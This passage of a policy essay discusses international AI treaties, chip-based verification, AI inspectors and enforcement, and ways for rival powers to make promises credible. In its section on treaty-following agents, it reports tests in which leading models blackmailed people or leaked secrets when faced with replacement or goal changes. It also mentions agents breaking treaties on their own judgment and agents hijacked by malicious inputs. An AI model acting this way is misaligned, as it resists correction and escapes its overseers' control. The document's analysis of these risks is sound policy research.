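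Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the amount used to train some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

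Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be little use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

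Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about 81 days what once took them two years. The treaty therefore also bans some AI research, but inspectors cannot check that ban by counting chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which they consider practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

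The other detailed proposal, *AI 2040* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario, known as Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, explains how it would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

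Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, estimated in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with those of the data centres themselves, but the estimates leave out the economic cost of slowing down.

The plan depends heavily on how much computing power a country could hide. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, and gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. According to a reply, this does not account for later detection. If a secret project could use that many chips as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for 16, it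 would pass their 10²⁴ limit in about 11 minutes. Plan A does not try to rule out such a project, but assumes it would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, by which time the open projects should have made safe progress.

Several groups are already working on the equipment. Chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so limiting the connections between chips should block training but allow ordinary use. In experiments, MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found that such limits distinguish the two activities. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps and a system that repeats computations to check them, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. But Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic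 open questions about the links between chips, including whether the optical signal would need amplifying after a tap splits it.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling Plan A "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for settling disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to spy.

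Chip monitoring has one great advantage over an AI inspector in that it can find evidence A never put in its files. Power use, sales records and satellite images could point to an undeclared data centre. An AI inspector could help most if A has declared all its chips but is using them to break the rules. It could read code to see whether a permitted training run used a banned method, compare a laboratory's stated plans with its internal messages, or check whether researchers had moved to a forbidden topic.

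An AI inspector could also reduce the risk of leaks under the MIRI treaty. To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a laboratory must give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all its training code and data. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leak sensitive information. An AI inspector could examine the same material and report only whether it complied. Plan A would make an inspector less necessary, because companies would have to publish nearly everything about their AI research. But A and B would first have to agree to give up many of the secrets an inspector is supposed to protect.

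Neither method solves the problem of an algorithm efficient enough to run on ordinary computers. One critic, discussing the scenario that the AI Futures Project posted online, argued that limits on giant data centres would not stop researchers from finding and publishing such an algorithm. An AI inspector might notice the discovery in a laboratory it monitored, but not in one outside the agreement.

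### Who would pay for AI inspectors

Forethought considers confidential monitoring one of the hardest of its tools to build, because the really useful versions may need very high reliability. It tentatively suggests some early uses. An AI inspector could confirm that a company in a lawsuit had withheld only legally privileged documents, show investors that a business was viable without revealing its detailed accounts, or verify that goods were ethically sourced without naming the suppliers.

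Customers might pay for all of these, and Forethought suggests working with an auditing firm or even buying one. But a company that forges its accounts can be prosecuted, so a commercial inspector can rely on the courts. A treaty inspector has to withstand a government that can forge records, tamper with hardware and protect its officials from punishment. Few businesses need that level of security, so their spending may produce better AI tools for reading documents but not an inspector that rival states could trust.

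That strengthens Forethought's case for philanthropic and government funding. Some philanthropic money may soon go to the chip-based approach, since Astral Codex Ten's author has recommended grants to organisations developing Plan A's monitoring technology. One of Forethought's proposed starting projects for AI inspectors is much more modest. It would find out whether two parties in the same room can establish exactly what code a computer in front of them is running.

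## How AI could make promises binding, and the dangers of doing so

Even if two rivals find terms that suit both, and an inspector can tell each whether the other is complying, the deal may fail if one side will later be strong enough to ignore it. Forethought's main example is a promise to share power whoever wins the AI race. The United States and China would agree on how to divide future resources before either knew which would win, and the winner would have to leave the loser its share.

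A made-up example shows why two rivals might both sign a deal and why the winner might then break it. Suppose each side values a share s of everything the two could control at √s, so a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. If they race at even odds, each has a half chance of getting everything, worth 1, and a half chance of getting nothing, so racing is worth 0.5 to each. An equal split is worth about 0.71, so both prefer a deal. If A's odds of winning rise to 90%, racing is worth 0.9 to A, so A demands at least 81% of the total. Once A has won, it would rather keep everything than accept any split. If it had promised B half, it would gain about 0.29 by breaking its word.

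### Why the deal has to come early

Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that the two powers must make such a deal early or never. In the example, when the odds are even, each side needs at least 25% of everything to accept, leaving half to bargain over. When A's odds are 90%, A needs at least 81% and B needs 1%, leaving only 18%. Moorhouse shows that waiting shrinks the expected gains even when one side is ahead. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a little extra to sign now.

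Moorhouse's own figures assume that governments dislike risk more strongly and care mainly about the order of magnitude of what they control. If the two sides gamble, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, while a deal gives each 5,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth no more to either side than a guaranteed 100 units. Even a leader with a 90% chance of winning would accept a deal for about 40% of the total.

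The room for a deal therefore depends heavily on attitudes to risk. If both governments valued resources in proportion to their amount, one with a 90% chance of winning would demand 90% of them, and neither side would gain from a deal. The two sides also have to agree on the odds, as Moorhouse assumes they do. If each put its own chances at 80%, each would demand 64% in the square-root example, and no split could satisfy both.

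Moorhouse also sees a benefit for everyone else, because a future with two centres of power would be more diverse than one under a single ruler. But most of the world's people live in neither country, and they could lose a great deal if the two governments divided up resources nobody owns yet.

The other two kinds of early deal are mainly for individuals. One insures people against uncertainty about how rich the future will be. In Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it, so Bob pays her 30 if the future is rich and she pays him 8 if it is poor. Her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6, and the deal raises that to 35.5. The other kind of deal depends on the answers to moral questions. Someone might care much more about doing good if moral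 realism (roughly, the view that there are moral facts) were true. They could agree to receive resources if it is true and give them up if it isn't, with an AI system as the judge.

### What could hold the winner to its promise

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose A would keep half under the deal but lose everything if it tried to cheat and failed. Because half is worth 0.71 to A, A would gain by cheating only if it thinks it has more than a 71% chance of success. An enforcer with a 30% chance of stopping A would be enough.

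*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could verifiably restrict their automated militaries to obey a treaty. One country's drones would then refuse an order to seize the other's share. Alternatively, a treaty bot could enforce the terms from outside. In Moorhouse's version, the United States and China would jointly build an impartial military, run by AI systems and strong enough to deter either of them. Human governments could never safely create such a force, because whoever captured it would rule everyone. But Moorhouse hopes the two powers could design AI systems whose motives were tamper-proof and easy to verify.

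Verifying how an AI model will behave is a lot to ask of present methods. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this task with older arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages but not the other, and verification relied on physical measurements. No comparable measurement can show what an AI model will do when a president orders it to attack.

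Moorhouse also considers keeping the two powers balanced as they grow, so that each can punish small violations by the other. This works only if each can see the other's strength, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed similar reasoning, limiting missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable. But a country might be able to build a decisive technology in secret.

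All these schemes require B to predict A's behaviour correctly. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines commitment ability in roughly this way, as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. The paper's taxonomy covers six ways to do this, all with serious weaknesses.

| Approach | How it makes a promise credible | Main weakness |
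|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Agents inspect each other's inner workings | Present AI systems are opaque |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether each agent is sincere | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Trust networks | Two parties deal through a third that both trust | The links depend on accidents of history and design |
| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism responds to a fixed trigger | It copes badly with complex terms and surprises |
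| Delegation | An agent with different incentives acts for its principal | Others must believe the incentives are real |
| Repetition and punishment | Cheats lose future deals or suffer penalties | One large enough betrayal can end the game |

A treaty bot has to be simple enough for both sides to check, which conflicts with the need for it to be sophisticated enough to apply a treaty to situations its drafters never imagined. A switch that cuts power to a data centre is easy to understand, but it can't judge whether a new research project violates the spirit of an agreement. An AI system might be able to judge that, but both sides would have much more trouble predicting its verdict.

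Forethought's design for AI arbitration addresses the same problem in ordinary contracts. The parties first confirm that the system has understood their agreement. If they later disagree, it collects records, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable views and explains its decision. It can then automatically release money that a third party holds in escrow, or impose a penalty. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper review, or a larger one to involve human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

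Forethought thinks current models can do basic versions of these steps, but can't handle conflicting evidence about real-world events or be as neutral as the full design requires. Practice on low-stakes disputes would not prepare the system for a power-sharing treaty, because rival states have no higher court to appeal to and an escrow account can't hold resources that don't exist yet.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

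A less ambitious approach is to restrict the AI agents that a government uses for its everyday work. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, Institute for Law & AI, 2025) proposes agents that obey their state unless an instruction would violate a designated treaty. An agent managing A's data centres would schedule the training runs A's officials asked for, but refuse any that exceeded the agreed limit.

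Ordinary AI agents could make treaties harder to keep. Officials asked to break an agreement may refuse, leak the order or fear prosecution. A loyal AI agent might do none of these. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. An agent might also break a treaty without being told to, because it judged that this would help its government. The other government could not tell whether the violation had been ordered, and might assume that it had.

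The technical conditions are demanding. Agents would have to interpret treaties competently, resist being hijacked by malicious inputs, and stay within their limits under pressure. In tests that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced being replaced or having their goals changed, often despite direct orders not to.

The authors want states to accept responsibility for what their agents do, under an updated reading of the existing rules on state responsibility. They see no need to make the agents legal persons. The agents could interpret treaties under the standard rules in the Vienna Convention, or a treaty could provide its own rules and a tribunal for disputes.

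Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that such agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. They would do so only if B could verify that A isn't also running unrestricted agents. A could also retrain an agent, or give the forbidden job to people. The proposal would therefore be most useful against accidental violations and junior officials who exceed their authority, and much less useful against a government determined to cheat.

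### What the United States could promise now

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is by Patell of GovAI and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both AI policy research organisations. They ask how the United States could make a credible unilateral promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. Without such reassurance, a rival might attack first.

Forethought gives two reasons why ordinary promises may not be enough. Penalties that matter today could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

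A government can't prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would pay too. In the model, a penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

Several of their options need no advanced AI:

- Regular diplomacy, which would give rivals repeated evidence of American intentions.
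- Appointing military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.
- Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and closing gaps in the reporting of covert action.
- Ending the exemption that allows the Defense Department to tell only a few members of Congress about its most secret weapons programmes, for any weapons developed with AI.

The government could also write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave, although models don't always follow them. None of these measures would physically stop a determined president. Patell and Guest argue that they could still prevent a war, because a rival won't be certain that domination is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would then act aggressively. If a rival puts each of these at 50%, given the ones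 before, it sees a 12.5% chance of disaster. Measures that halved its estimate of the last probability would cut that to about 6%.

Their more speculative options would make breaking a promise much more damaging for the United States. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. The chips already exist, so the main obstacle is political. Other ideas need new technology, such as weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A weapon that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace may be more realistic, since it only needs to detect its location, not determine who started the war.

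### Threats and the race to commit first

Technology that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Countries could use it for defence, by committing to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, or for extortion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a group that values many lives, including those of its own members, cannot currently make a credible threat to destroy them, which gives reckless groups an advantage in blackmail. Commitment technology might let other groups make such threats credibly too.

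Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry about a race to extort opponents in this way. Kokotajlo explains the logic in *The Commitment Races problem* with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out their steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

The same could happen in the power-sharing talks. Suppose the odds are even and A irrevocably programs its delegate to reject any share below 74%. B then does slightly better by accepting 26%, which is worth 0.51 to it, than by racing, which is worth 0.5. B can prevent this by committing first, so both have a reason to commit quickly, before they have thought through the consequences. If both commit to 74%, they lose a deal that would have suited them equally well.

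Leskelä suggests that cooperative promises may be easier to make credible than threats, because verifying a complicated commitment often takes the other side's help, and the target of a threat can refuse to look. Simple destructive machines are the exception, because anyone can understand them. If they are automatic, they could also carry out a threat after a false alarm and cause damage nobody wanted. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons.

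### Whether a deal can be revocable and still credible

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that treaties enforced by AI could continue indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. People might sign away future resources before they understand their value. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in the 1990s, when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth and most people quickly sold them for very little.

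Moorhouse proposes several safeguards. Parties would have to show that they understood a deal, and could stake only a fraction of their future resources, perhaps 10%. A judge or an agreed AI model could void a deal if someone had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time, but not simply because they had lost the bet.

These rules are mainly for individuals and don't all transfer to governments. Nobody could make two presidents sit a test, although ratification by legislatures might serve a similar purpose. A right to cancel is even harder to transfer. The winner of the AI race would always have a reason to call the original deal a mistake, so A's promise would be worthless if A could cancel alone.

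Letting the parties cancel a promise only by mutual consent avoids this problem. B would not release A from a promise that still benefited B, so the promise would remain credible, but the two could escape terms they both regretted. This would not help if only one side had made a foolish deal. Only an independent judge could help that side, and by then the winner might control the AI model chosen as judge. The parties could agree to use a model they had already sealed and tested, but it would lack the wisdom they had hoped to gain by waiting.

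An expiry date is another option. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which made it easier to sign. But as Moorhouse points out, two powers that expect to renegotiate may race for a stronger position before the deadline.

Limiting the stakes looks much more promising, since it makes a deal both safer and easier to enforce. In the square-root example, if the winner promises the loser only a tenth of everything, the deal is worth about 0.63 to each side at even odds, compared with 0.5 for racing and 0.71 for an equal split. It achieves almost two-thirds of the gain that an equal split offers over racing, because the first few per cent matter most to a side that would otherwise have nothing. The winner's gain from cheating falls from 0.29 under an equal split to 0.05. If the winner would lose everything in a failed attempt, even a 6% chance of failure would deter it.

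### When the stronger side stops needing the deal

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. Moorhouse recognises the problem and is unsure whether a high-stakes deal could work, but is "more hopeful than not".

The objection is decisive against a treaty that relies on the winner's honour or reputation. It has less force if the loser's share is small and an enforcement system is in place before either side pulls ahead. Even then, A might find a way to disable the system once its AI is far better than B's. This risk is greater because the deal is most attractive early on, before anyone has tested the system.

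The two powers could negotiate such a deal at the convention that MacAskill (2026) proposes in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*. An expert panel would decide when AI had crossed a threshold marking the start of the intelligence explosion. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and host the convention, which would be open to countries that verifiably paused too. Delegates would draft treaties on AI development, newly available resources, the protection of democracy and other urgent questions. A month might be long enough to agree on the loser's share, especially if AI delegates helped find the terms. It would probably be far too short to build an enforcer that both powers trusted, so work on one would have to start years earlier.
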